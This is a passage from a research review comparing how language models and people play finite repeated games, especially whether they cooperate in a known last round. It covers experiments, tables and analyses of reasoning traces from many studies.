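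Suppose a model cooperates until its partner defects, then defects for good, and treats round 10 like any other round. Against these 13 strategies, it would cooperate in the last round with the eight cooperative ones and almost never with the other five, or about 62% of the time overall. It would never exploit a partner that had cooperated throughout. A model with a final-round cooperation rate of 57% could therefore be cooperating almost fully with cooperative partners.

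The round-by-round figures partly support this reading. Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation rate falls from 100% in round 1 to 71% in round 2, too early for the end of the match to matter, presumably because some partners defected in round 1. Over the whole match, the model cooperates 92.8% of the time after its partner cooperates and 4.5% of the time after its partner defects. If those rates still held in round 10, its 56.9% cooperation rate in that round would mean that partners had cooperated in round 9 in about 59% of matches, compared with an average of 72% over the first nine rounds. Either partners had become less cooperative by then, or the model had begun to defect against some that were still cooperating. Final-round rates split by the partner's previous move would show which happened, but Affonso does not report them.

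Affonso reports a result that comes closer to a direct test. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, the leading Claude models cooperated in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated, even though defecting in the last round would have earned them 5 points instead of 3. Each model played only one such match.

"Terminal value" is a loose description even if the Claude models always cooperate with cooperative partners in round 10. They almost never cooperate after a defection, so they cannot value their own cooperation unconditionally. They might value mutual cooperation, like the players in the second model by Kreps and colleagues, who enjoy cooperating with a cooperator. But Affonso's data do not distinguish that preference from a habit of repeating the partner's last move without considering how many rounds remain, because both would lead to the same choices.

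### Ten rounds between cooperative partners

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, ran a smaller experiment that avoids most of these complications. They used only the standard prisoner's dilemma, with the options labelled L and R. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B each played the other four and a copy of itself, for 15 pairings in total. The researchers told the models that the game would last at least ten rounds in one version and exactly ten in the other.

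When told the game would last "at least ten rounds", every model cooperated in every round. When told it would last "exactly ten", four of the five did the same, but GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the last in every game. GPT-5 scored 32 points against each of the other models, which scored 27. Two copies of GPT-5 scored 28 each, and any two of the other models scored 30 each.

No model defected before round 10, so none of the final-round defections was a response to an earlier defection by the partner. Pal and colleagues call the four models' failure to defect in the last round remarkable, since it requires only seeing that defection scores higher whatever the other player does. Announcing the end made no difference to these four models, so a failure at backward induction alone can't explain their play.

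Further experiments by Pal and colleagues suggest that some of these models respond little to incentives in general. When the researchers varied the chance that the game would end after each round from 1% to 50%, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 kept the same strategy. In another experiment, mutual cooperation was always worth 10 points, while the payoff for mutual defection rose from 0 to 10. Even at 10, when mutual cooperation was no better than mutual defection, Claude Sonnet 4 played tit-for-tat, which opens with cooperation. GPT-5 cooperated less as cooperating meant giving up more points, and defected almost constantly when it had to give up the most.

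This is evidence that Claude Sonnet 4 plays from a fixed habit of reciprocating rather than a considered preference for helping its partner. Gemini 2.5 Pro is harder to classify because it became less willing to cooperate as the chance of the game ending rose, yet it cooperated in a round it knew was the last.

The main weakness of the ten-round test is its small size, with only 15 pairings and one wording for each version. The researchers chose settings that make the models' answers nearly deterministic, so running the test again would probably produce the same moves, but a different prompt might change them.

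Llama 3.3 70B behaved very differently under two test procedures. In Pal and colleagues' test, it cooperated in every round with every partner. In Affonso's, it cooperated about 20% of the time overall, and less often after its partner had cooperated (14%) than after its partner had defected (22%). Affonso used a setting that makes answers more random and matched the models with less cooperative partners, but neither difference would obviously make the model cooperate less after its partner cooperated. The labels may explain this, because an example in Affonso's supplement suggests that the letter standing for cooperation might change from one round to the next. If so, a model that simply repeated a letter would switch between cooperating and defecting.

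### Whether defection spreads to earlier rounds

If a model defects only in round 10, we can't tell whether it would start defecting in round 9 once it had learned to expect the last-round defection. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large moved towards defection by the end of a ten-round public goods game. Each group consisted of three copies of the same model, which knew the number of rounds. Each copy chose whether to keep 10 points or put them in a pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.1, 2 or 2.9 and divided equally. A player that contributed was therefore about 6.3, 3.3 or 0.3 points worse off than if it had kept the points.

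Between 40% and 60% of players contributed at the start, and more did when the multiplier was higher. Contributions then fell, more steeply when the prompts were in Vietnamese than in English. By round 10, most groups had converged on keeping the points.

This decline is weak evidence of foresight. The trend Huynh and colleagues describe is an average over groups instructed to be selfish and groups instructed to be cooperative. Cooperation also fell gradually, without a clear drop near the end. A player that stops contributing because others have stopped would produce the same curve even if it ignored the number of rounds. A comparison with groups that didn't know which round was last would have helped, but the experiment had none. Each condition also had only six to ten runs.

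Huynh and colleagues also ran a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, but they describe the numbers in the prompt sometimes as payoffs and sometimes as penalties. The option they label as defection is dominant only if the numbers are penalties, so their results are hard to use.

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested for unravelling more directly. In experiments with people, the first defection tends to come earlier as players gain experience of the whole game. Jung and colleagues looked for the same shift in five small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and three reasoning models. Five copies of a model formed a group, and every pair played a match of exactly ten rounds. The groups then played further series of matches, and each copy could see an anonymous record of the earlier ones. The prompt told the models to maximise their total score.

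The human pattern did not clearly appear. Many matches had no long period of cooperation that could shrink from the end, because models defected early, apparently at random, or switched back and forth. The round of first defection is also a poor measure of this kind of play. It is round 2 both for a model that defects only in round 2 of ten and for one that defects from round 2 onward. The absence of unravelling in these groups is therefore weak evidence about whether the models were committed to cooperating.

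Jung and colleagues then told two of the five copies in each group to keep cooperating and not to defect just because the end was near. In the reasoning models, the three copies without this instruction first defected about 0.6 rounds later than before. In the other two models, Gemma and Llama, they first defected about 1.4 rounds earlier on average, almost entirely because Gemma's first defection came nearly three rounds earlier. Llama's hardly changed. Gemma may have been exploiting its more cooperative partners, or it may have been reacting to a longer and more varied record of play.

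GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro would be better subjects for this test, since they cooperate for most of a match and defect at the end. Two copies of GPT-5 could play several ten-round matches, with both seeing the results of earlier matches. After a few matches that ended in mutual defection, a player reasoning backward should start defecting in round 9, and in later matches in round 8. Neither Affonso nor Pal and colleagues showed the models results from earlier matches, so their experiments can't show whether this would happen.

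### The last move of a centipede game

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* asked eight models to choose at each of the six decisions in a centipede game. The researchers read each model's probabilities of answering "take" or "pass" directly, without letting it reason first. At the first decision, a player can take 30 points and leave the partner 10. The amounts grow until the sixth decision, where the player can take 180 and leave 60. In one version, passing then splits the points equally, and in the other it leaves both players with nothing.

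The sixth decision is the closest equivalent to the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, because no later move can reward or punish the player. In the version with an equal division, taking earns that player more than passing, but GPT-5.1 still passed, as it had at every earlier decision. In the version where the last pass destroys everything, its probability of taking rose sharply in the second half of the game. The two versions differ only in what happens after the sixth decision, so the model's answers depended on the final payoffs.

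GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, took the larger share from the third decision on. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* suggests that OpenAI may have corrected a tendency to please users, but does not test this.

GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 31B took at nearly every decision, which is the move that backward induction gives. But GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5 9B had overall success rates below 23% on a comprehension test that the researchers borrowed from an experiment with people, while most of the models exceeded 97%. A model that doesn't understand the rules can still choose the equilibrium move, perhaps because it picks the larger immediate payoff, so the choice alone doesn't show good reasoning. Likewise, GPT-5 Nano's constant defection in Affonso's experiment does not show that it worked through the game from the end.

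GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama 3.3 70B followed a less regular pattern. Both were less likely to take at the fourth decision, and also at the sixth when passing led to an equal division. In these games one player makes the odd-numbered decisions and the other makes the even-numbered ones, so the models may have been responding to their role, even though backward induction leads to the same choice in either role.

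### When the players don't know the horizon

These results count as departures from equilibrium only because the models knew when the game would end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* had to correct its first version, which described a game of 7 to 15 rounds with an upper limit known to both players. In the game that the program ran, the players never knew when the game would end.

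Counting only genuine answers, models cooperated 94.5% of the time in the first two rounds and 89.5% of the time in rounds 11 to 15. The maximum number of rounds was hidden from the players, so this is not evidence of a departure from equilibrium. If they had known it, the departure would have been large and persistent. The players also exchanged messages before each move, which gave them another way to build trust.

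The moves alone can't reveal such a mistake. Four of the models Pal and colleagues tested cooperated in round 10 under both prompts, so someone who saw only these models' moves could not tell which game they were playing.

A second error in the audited study had the opposite effect. The program limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments), and Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, often used them all before stating its choice. The program recorded these empty answers as defections, which happened in 1,498 of the model's 1,920 moves. The false defections lowered the recorded cooperation rate for all models to 76% in the late rounds, and the study's first version attributed "strategic defection timing" to Kimi K2.

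This error could be especially misleading in end-game research because it would look like late defection. The history in the prompt grows with each round, so a model may reason for longer and run out of space more often near the end. Affonso excluded unreadable answers instead of replacing them, and reports that they made up less than 1% of the total.

### Models that remain untested

The newest models in these experiments are Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, so the results don't cover later generations of Claude, GPT and Gemini. Affonso's leading models also never played each other or their own copies, so no one has shown what two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 do in a tenth round that both know is the last.

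The results so far give little basis for predicting how later models behave. Affonso found that overall cooperation among OpenAI's models fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but was 23% in the larger GPT-5.3 and 48% in its successor, GPT-5.4. Among Google's models, it rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56% in Gemini 3 Pro, then fell to 36% in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Final-round behaviour can change just as quickly. Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in every last round in Pal and colleagues' experiments, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in none of the last rounds in Affonso's.

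## How people play the same games, and how closely models match them

If language models cooperate because they imitate people, their play should resemble human play. Economists and psychologists have run prisoner's dilemmas, centipede games and public goods games with people for decades, so there is plenty of data for comparison. People cooperate much more than backward induction predicts, but most stop cooperating before the end.

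### How people learn to play a ten-round game

In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Selten and Stoecker (1986) had 35 people play 25 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new anonymous partner. Experienced players typically cooperated until shortly before the end and then defected.

Selten and Stoecker explain this with a theory of learning. A player begins each game intending to cooperate up to a certain round. A player whose partner defects first may plan to defect earlier in the next game, and one who defects first may plan to wait longer. Defection can therefore spread to earlier rounds even if nobody reasons backward from round 10. The models tested by Affonso and by Pal and colleagues were like beginners in this respect, because they saw no results from earlier matches.

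James Andreoni and John Miller (1993) tested whether people cooperate to build a reputation, as Kreps and colleagues had proposed, or because some of them are altruists. Some players kept the same partner for ten rounds, while others changed partners after every round, so they could not build a reputation. People who kept the same partner cooperated more, as the reputation theory predicts, but some people kept cooperating even with strangers. Andreoni and Miller concluded that players are right to expect to meet an occasional altruist.

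The two experiments seem to conflict on the effect of experience. With practice, the first defection came earlier in Selten and Stoecker's games and later in Andreoni and Miller's. To resolve this, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed earlier experiments and ran a new one. They found that practice has two opposite effects. It leads more pairs to start cooperating, which makes the average first defection later, but it also makes the first defection earlier among pairs that do cooperate.

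Suppose half of the beginners' pairs defect in round 1 and the other half first defect in round 9, so the average first defection is in round 5. If, with experience, every pair learns to cooperate and first defects in round 8, the average rises to 8, even though cooperation now ends one round earlier where it had existed before.

By the end of these experiments, most players follow a threshold strategy, which means they cooperate with a cooperative partner up to some round and defect from then on. Of the five models in Pal and colleagues' test, only GPT-5 played like these experienced people.

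### Centipede games and chess players

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey (1992) studied centipede games in which the total amount of money grew with each pass. Few players took the larger share on the first move, and most games ended somewhere in the middle. McKelvey and Palfrey could explain the results by assuming that about 5% of players were altruists, whom selfish players had reason to imitate early in the game.

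Chess players often work out a move by reasoning backward from later positions, so we might expect them to stop sooner. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij tested this in 2009, and Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff later tried to replicate the result. *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium* (Levin and Zhang, 2022) reports both sets of results for a six-decision game. The table shows the percentage of players reaching each decision who stopped the game there.

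| First and second player | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, student | 3 | 17 | 42 | 65 | 82 | 83 |
| Student, chess player | 30 | 52 | 61 | 69 | 100 | – |
| Chess player, student | 38 | 44 | 56 | 61 | 100 | – |
| Two chess players (Palacios-Huerta and Volij) | 73 | 64 | 90 | 100 | – | – |
| Two chess players (Levitt and colleagues) | 4 | 10 | 19 | 35 | 59 | 63 |

The two experiments with pairs of chess players had conflicting results. Every grandmaster in the first experiment stopped at the first opportunity, but none of the sixteen grandmasters in the second did. Skill at backward reasoning is therefore not enough to predict what someone will do in this game.

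Students who moved first stopped immediately in 3% of games against another student and in 30% of games against a chess player. The students were no better at reasoning when they faced chess players, so the difference must come from what they expected of their partners. Levin and Zhang can reproduce much of the data by assuming that each player thinks the partner may be choosing at random. The best-fitting probability is 35% for pairs of students, 10% for mixed pairs, zero for chess players in the first experiment and 50% for those in the second. But they chose these probabilities to fit the results, and the probabilities don't explain why chess players in the two experiments would expect such different things of their partners.

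Levin and Zhang acknowledge that their theory can't explain mistakes in games with a dominant action. The sixth and last decision of the centipede game is a similar case. In their version of the game, stopping there gives the player $128 and the partner $32, while passing gives the player $64 and the partner $256. Seven of the 19 chess players who reached this decision in the second experiment passed. Caring about the partner could justify passing if the player valued each of the partner's dollars at more than 2/7 of their own. Cooperating with a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma requires a much larger weight, 2/3. But only 19 of the 102 games reached the last decision, after both players had passed repeatedly, and only 7% of all games ended with a pass there.

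### Giving models the same instructions as people

A model that copied human choices would cooperate less in the last round and contribute less to a public good over time. Its choices would also vary from run to run, as choices vary from person to person.

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* tests this by repeating with six models an experiment that the economist Pedro Dal Bó ran with people. The prompts told the models that they were undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. Some games had one, two or four rounds, and the players knew which. Others continued after each round with a probability of 0%, 50% or 75%, which gives the same average lengths. Each player got 65 points if both cooperated and 35 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 100 and the cooperator got 10. With these payoffs, cooperating with a cooperator is worthwhile for a player who values the partner's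 points at more than 0.64 of its own, almost the same threshold as with the usual payoffs.

The table gives the percentage of choices that were cooperative.

| Length of game | People | Six models together | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 10 | 16 | 38 | 25 | 22 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 rounds | 10 | 21 | 25 | 38 | 38 | 25 | 3 | 0 |
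| 4 rounds | 21 | 24 | 31 | 41 | 47 | 21 | 3 | 2 |
| 0% chance of another round | 9 | 33 | 100 | 63 | 31 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 50% chance | 27 | 38 | 100 | 65 | 48 | 23 | 9 | 2 |
| 75% chance | 38 | 38 | 99 | 66 | 37 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

The one-round game is the closest equivalent to a last round. People cooperated 10% of the time and the models 16%, which is fairly close, but the models differed widely from each other. Some cooperated in up to 38% of their choices, while two reasoning models never cooperated. In the four-round game, the averages for people and models are even closer, but the models again differed widely. Each model made only about 32 choices in the one-round game, so the individual percentages are rough.

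A game with a 0% chance of another round is equivalent to a one-round game, and people treated the two alike, cooperating 9% and 10% of the time. When the one-round game was described as having a 0% chance of another round, cooperation rose from 38% to 100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 25% to 63% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* attributes such changes to wording about the future, which seems to prompt cooperation even when the stated chance of another round is zero. People cooperated more when that chance rose from 50% to 75%, while the models' average cooperation rate hardly changed.

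Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, found a similar insensitivity in five small open models. In their human data, people cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner for 100 rounds, but only 28.5% when their partners kept changing and could not reward them later. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round under both conditions, and two other models cooperated more with changing partners. The prompt printed in the paper told the model that it was a human with limited ability to calculate. The test was small and the prompt did not announce an end, so the result is evidence about how well models imitate people in general, not about the last round.

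In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round prisoner's dilemma games with the usual payoffs, and told the models when the game would end. The models' partners cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Because the partners' choices did not depend on what the model did, defecting in every round would have scored highest against any of them. The models had to infer this from a record of the last ten rounds.

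Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time with any partner that sometimes defected, and almost always with one that never did. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more forgiving, especially towards partners that defected less than 30% of the time. Fontana and colleagues do not examine the last round separately. But in at least half of the runs with a partner that always cooperated, the models never defected, so they must have cooperated in round 100, the last round.

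Fontana and colleagues conclude that the models were at least as cooperative as a typical person. This comparison is loose because the human results come from earlier experiments in which people played each other and the game could end after any round. Nobody has shown how people would treat the same randomly playing partners in a game announced to last 100 rounds.

### Teo's test with a public goods game

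Teo compared people and models more closely, using the ten-round public goods game in which each of four players receives 20 tokens a round. The human data came from 96 people in St. Gallen, Switzerland. Teo gave the same task to Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Each size had a base version and an instruction-tuned version. Teo also varied the randomness of the answers (five levels), the numerical precision of the model (two levels) and the description of the task (neutral, cooperative or competitive). For each of the 360 resulting combinations, Teo ran 24 groups of four copies to match the number of people.

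The people began by contributing about half of their tokens, and their contributions then fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size, by between 0.13 and 0.24 tokens a round. Their contributions fell in a few settings, all with the 3-billion-parameter model under the competitive description, and the steepest decline was 0.63 tokens a round.

Teo puts the human contribution in round 10, the last round, at about 3 tokens. With the neutral description, the instruction-tuned models contributed much more, from 8.0 tokens (the 32-billion-parameter model) to 15.6 (the 7-billion-parameter model).

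Teo then tested separately whether the models respond to what others contribute. The prompt stated how much each of the other three players would put in, from 0 to 20 tokens. For every extra token from the others, the 32-billion-parameter model added between 0.47 and 0.70 of its own, depending on the randomness setting. Among people, conditional cooperators add between 0.5 and 0.7. The smaller models responded less.

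The largest model reacts to others much as people do when it makes a single decision, but contributions in its groups don't decline as they do in human groups. Teo concludes that the models keep to a fixed level of cooperation, but the slopes alone don't establish this. If each player contributes 6 tokens plus 0.6 of the others' average contribution in the previous round, a group that starts at 10 tokens will rise towards 15, even though every player is responding to the others. If the players contribute only the 0.6 share, the same group falls from 10 tokens to 6 and then to 3.6. Teo does not report how much the models contribute when the others contribute nothing, so flat or rising contributions could come from models that respond to others but have a generous minimum contribution.

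#### The announced last round

Teo's tests of how models respond to the game's length are more informative. When the prompt gave an 80% chance of another round instead of a fixed ten rounds, the instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 more tokens. The smaller models and all the base models contributed the same in both versions. When Teo added a sentence announcing the final round, the large model still contributed its usual amount at four of the five randomness settings, and Teo treats the exception as noise. People usually contribute somewhat less in the last round.

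A prosocial disposition alone does not easily explain this combination. In the last round, a player who contributes a token loses 0.6 and the other three players gain 1.2 in total, so a player who values others' tokens more than half as much as its own would contribute. But if the large model gives more in an open-ended game because of future rewards, it should give less in the last round, when no future rewards remain. Teo's explanation, that the model responds to the type of game and not to which round it is in, fits better.

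Two features of the prompts weaken this result. The models had to answer with only a number, so they could not reason in writing. The example prompt Teo prints also lists just two earlier rounds of a ten-round task before announcing the final round. If the actual test used such a short history, the models had contradictory information about where they were in the game. Qwen 2.5 is also several generations old, and some of the newer models Affonso tested respond sharply to the last round.

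Teo also compared models with people in a version where players could pay a token to take three tokens away from someone else after seeing the contributions. Among people, the option to punish raises contributions in the final round from about 3 tokens to 15. The models contributed slightly less when they could punish, and three of the six model sizes tended to punish the players who had contributed most. The amounts of punishment are unreliable because Teo's program counted unreadable answers as zero, but this doesn't affect the finding that the models' contributions didn't rise.

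#### Base and instruction-tuned versions

Of the five settings that Teo varied, instruction tuning had the largest effect on contributions in round 1. Instruction-tuned models contributed 0.120 more than base models in Teo's standardised units, while the next largest effect, from randomness, was 0.020. Instruction-tuned models also contributed more in the second half of the game. Teo suggests that instruction tuning gives the model an expectation of cooperation that the base model lacks.

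The base models also contributed well above zero under every combination of settings, so in this family instruction tuning seems to have strengthened an existing tendency to contribute. The size of the effect is uncertain because some of the difference may come from the wording of the prompts. Teo asked the instruction-tuned models to decide on an amount, but gave the base models an unfinished sentence about how many tokens a participant places in the pot.

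#### Variety between players

Some people in these games contribute nothing, some match the others and a few contribute everything. Teo compared the full range of models' contributions with people's using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two groups in the share of players who contribute any given amount or less. The distance is 0 for groups with identical distributions and 1 for groups that do not overlap. The average for each model size was between 0.40 and 0.52, so none came close to matching people.

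Making the answers more random spread a model's choices around a single typical amount but did not create distinct types of player. In a second game, where players choose a number between 0 and 100 and try to get closest to two thirds of the average, the 32-billion-parameter model answered 44.44 at every level of randomness. People's answers average about 37 and form several clusters.

Teo got much closer to the human range by mixing models with different settings. On a measure of relative spread, people score 0.200, a single setting scored 0.109, and the mixture scored 0.179. A collection of models can resemble a group of people even when no single model plays like a person, which is another reason to be careful with averages over many models.

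### Predicting what people choose

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) studied imitation on a far larger scale. They collected transcripts of psychology experiments, including repeated games and public goods games, with about 208,000 participants and 26 million responses. They measured the probability a model gave to each choice a participant made, given the instructions and everything that had happened so far.

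Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison, and in every type of experiment. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but it has been growing. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

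Post-trained models also tend to give less varied answers, which could lower their scores without changing their most likely answer. Binz and colleagues therefore checked how often a model's most likely answer matched the person's. Post-trained models did worse on this measure too, so reduced variety can't fully explain their lower scores. Telling the models a participant's age, nationality or education hardly improved their predictions for individuals, so it is perhaps unsurprising that models told to be Los Angeles undergraduates did not play like them.

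These results make it less likely that assistants cooperate because they copy human choices, since the training that produces an assistant generally weakens this copying. But further training doesn't always weaken it. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model that researchers had trained further on records of human choices, and it predicted people better than it had before that training, even in new tasks.

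These results are indirect evidence about cooperation. The averages cover tasks ranging from recognising words to gambling, and a model that predicts people less well could cooperate either more or less than they do. A model might also correctly predict that most people defect in round 10 and still cooperate when it plays the game itself.

### Copying choices and copying advice

Affonso reports that people cooperate in 10 to 20% of last rounds. A model that reproduced the mixture of human choices would cooperate at that rate, and one that always made the most common human choice would never cooperate in the last round. Neither would reach the much higher rates that Affonso found for Claude Opus 4.6 and that Pal and colleagues found for four of their five models. People may cooperate more often in the last round after nine rounds of mutual cooperation, which would be a fairer comparison for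 Pal and colleagues' games. However, the experienced players in Selten and Stoecker's experiment typically defected before the end, even with cooperative partners.

Downes and colleagues favour the alternative explanation that models imitate what people write about cooperation. Records of experiments are probably a tiny part of a model's training text compared with advice, stories and moral arguments, and people often recommend more cooperation than they practise. A model that had learned from these recommendations would not need to contribute less in later rounds, because advice to be fair applies in the last round as much as in the first. Its choices could also vary less than people's, since many people give the same advice. The mismatches that Teo and others found therefore count against the idea that models copy human choices, but do not refute this explanation.

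Game theory textbooks recommend defection in a finite game, while popular accounts recommend tit-for-tat. The wording of the prompt might affect which advice a model follows. This could explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated so much more when the prompt described a single round as a game with no chance of continuing. But the idea that models follow people's advice is hard to test, because almost any pattern of play will match something that people have written.

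Researchers could ask a model what most people would do in a given last round, what a player should do in that round, and what it would choose itself. If it predicts defection but recommends and chooses cooperation, it isn't simply copying the behavior it predicts. That result would fit either a prosocial disposition or imitation of advice, since a model with such a disposition would presumably recommend cooperation too.

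Post-training blurs this distinction further, because developers choose or commission many of the examples that an assistant learns from. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares how base and post-trained models continue the same passages, and reports that post-training moves the text away from ordinary human writing. That finding concerns style, not opinions about fairness. But if an assistant has learned to write like the helpful, considerate author of its training examples, it may also have learned to play as that author would. Imitating the examples and acquiring a prosocial disposition could then be the same change.

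## The reasons models give, and what more reasoning does

If models cooperate in the last round because their reasoning fails, their written reasons should contain mistakes, and they should cooperate less when they reason longer. Experiments with models released between 2023 and 2025 found both patterns. But a model can make a mistake while justifying a choice it would have made anyway, and longer reasoning can change both what a model aims for and how well it calculates.

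### GPT-4's reasons for cooperating in the last round

Guo (2023), in *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, had GPT-4 play five-round prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself and explain each choice before making it. Mutual cooperation paid each player $200 and mutual defection $100. If only one defected, the defector got $300 and the cooperator nothing. Each prompt gave the number of rounds left and told the model to maximise its total payoff. It also told the model to pretend to be a human who cared about payoffs, thought strategically and was either selfish or concerned with fairness.

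Guo ran 100 games for each pairing. Two "fair" players cooperated in 99.4% of their choices, compared with 18.9% when a fair player met a selfish one and 9.1% when both were selfish. Across the three pairings, players cooperated 207 times in the last round. Fair pairs defected only about six times across all five rounds, so they must have made at least 194 of those 207 choices.

Guo checked the explanations of these choices for three errors: claiming that defecting could make the partner defect in the same round, treating mutual defection as a reason not to defect, and citing the risk of retaliation after the game had ended. About 80% of the explanations contained at least one of these errors.

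One player wrote that "Any potential gain from defecting is outweighed by the risk of both players defecting". But defecting earns the player $100 instead of nothing if the partner defects, and $300 instead of $200 if the partner cooperates. The risk of both defecting is therefore a reason to cooperate only if the player's own defection makes the partner's more likely.

Another player correctly noted that defecting would give it the highest payoff and that nobody could retaliate. It then cooperated because its partner might expect a betrayal and defect, even though a cooperator would get nothing in that case. It understood that the game was ending but missed that defection was the dominant action, which is the basic failure Teo's account proposes.

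#### Limits of the evidence

The prompt gave the model a reason to cooperate. With Guo's payoffs, a player who values a dollar for its partner at more than half a dollar for itself is better off cooperating in the last round, whatever the partner does. A model instructed to care about fairness could therefore cooperate without making a mistake, although the prompt also included an instruction to maximise its own payoff. The instruction to act like a human may also have encouraged the model to make human mistakes.

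The assigned character had a large effect even when players had the same recent history. After a round of mutual cooperation, fair players cooperated again 99.4% of the time and selfish players 62.9%. Both had the same model and payoffs, so a general inability to compare payoffs can't explain the difference. The instruction to be fair may have largely decided the choice, with the errors appearing only in the model's justification for it.

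Guo reports that fewer than 20% of the explanations for cooperating in the first four rounds showed signs of altruism, while more than 95% mentioned building a reputation. In those rounds a selfish player also has a reason to cooperate, so a model can justify cooperating without mentioning the partner's welfare. Guo gives no altruism figure for the last round, where it would be more informative. An explanation can also contain both an error and a concern for fairness. The player who worried about mutual defection also wrote that continued cooperation would be fair to both.

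GPT-4 did the coding as well as the playing, although Guo checked a random sample by hand. The coding also counts the thought "if I defect, my partner will too" as an error, which is open to dispute. The thought is mistaken if the partner is independent but, on the evidential view, not if the partner is a close enough copy. GPT-4 was playing a copy of itself, but the prompt described the partner only as another player.

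*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this information can matter. Nine models played a single-round prisoner's dilemma, and all except GPT-4o defected almost every time. When the prompt said that the two players were 100% similar, six of the nine always cooperated. In their reasoning, the models mostly cited their own payoff and the likelihood that a similar partner would choose the same action, and rarely the players' combined welfare. An argument that Guo counts as an error can therefore be a considered reason in another experiment. Guo gives one figure for all three errors, so we can't subtract the disputed one from the 80%.

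### Whether written reasons determine the choice

A model's explanation of its choice is also generated text, and it may not describe how the model made the choice. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, warn that written thoughts may rationalise choices instead of determining them. Guo's players wrote their reasons before choosing, so the reasons could have influenced the choice, but the model might already have been likely to cooperate before writing them.

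Researchers can test this by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the choice changes. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this in repeated games where models often cooperated less as they saw more of the past. The decline was often smaller when the models had to answer without written reasoning. The researchers also trained Mistral 7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, all taken from a public goods game. With 80 past rounds visible, its cooperation rate rose by 15 to 79 percentage points in four different games.

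This suggests that what a model writes before choosing can affect the choice. However, 98% of the reasoning that passed the researchers' filter for long-term thinking ended in cooperation, so the model may have partly learned to cooperate directly. The games also had no known last round, where long-term benefits would give no reason to cooperate.

Affonso compared the words that models used while choosing. Anthropic's models mentioned fairness and mutual benefit two to three times as often as other developers' models, and its leading models still mentioned them in the last round. Gemini 3 models often mentioned trust and reputation through round 9, then switched to words such as "strategic" and "defect" in round 10, when they stopped cooperating.

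The change in Gemini's vocabulary fits the explanation that it had been cooperating to protect its reputation. The Claude models' vocabulary is harder to interpret. "Mutual benefit" could express concern for the partner or the mistaken belief that cooperating in the last round earns the player more. Coding the Claude models' last-round explanations for Guo's three errors would help distinguish these possibilities. It would also show whether the models mention the extra points from defecting before deciding against it.

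### Models that reason before they answer

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested the effect of longer reasoning on GPT-4o in a single-round public goods game for four players. The experimenters doubled all contributions and divided the total equally, so a player lost half of what it put in. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 when it worked through 15 reasoning steps first. Most of the drop came in the first five or six steps. Asking the model to reconsider its first answer also reduced cooperation, by 58%.

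GPT-4o wrote these reasoning steps itself. In the example that Li and Shirado give, the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", which gave the model a selfish goal as well as more reasoning to do. If many other trials included similar steps, the experiment can't separate the effect of better calculation from the effect of this goal.

Li and Shirado then compared three ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers, again with 100 trials each. The table includes the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum to give away.

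| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to public good | Average share given in dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |

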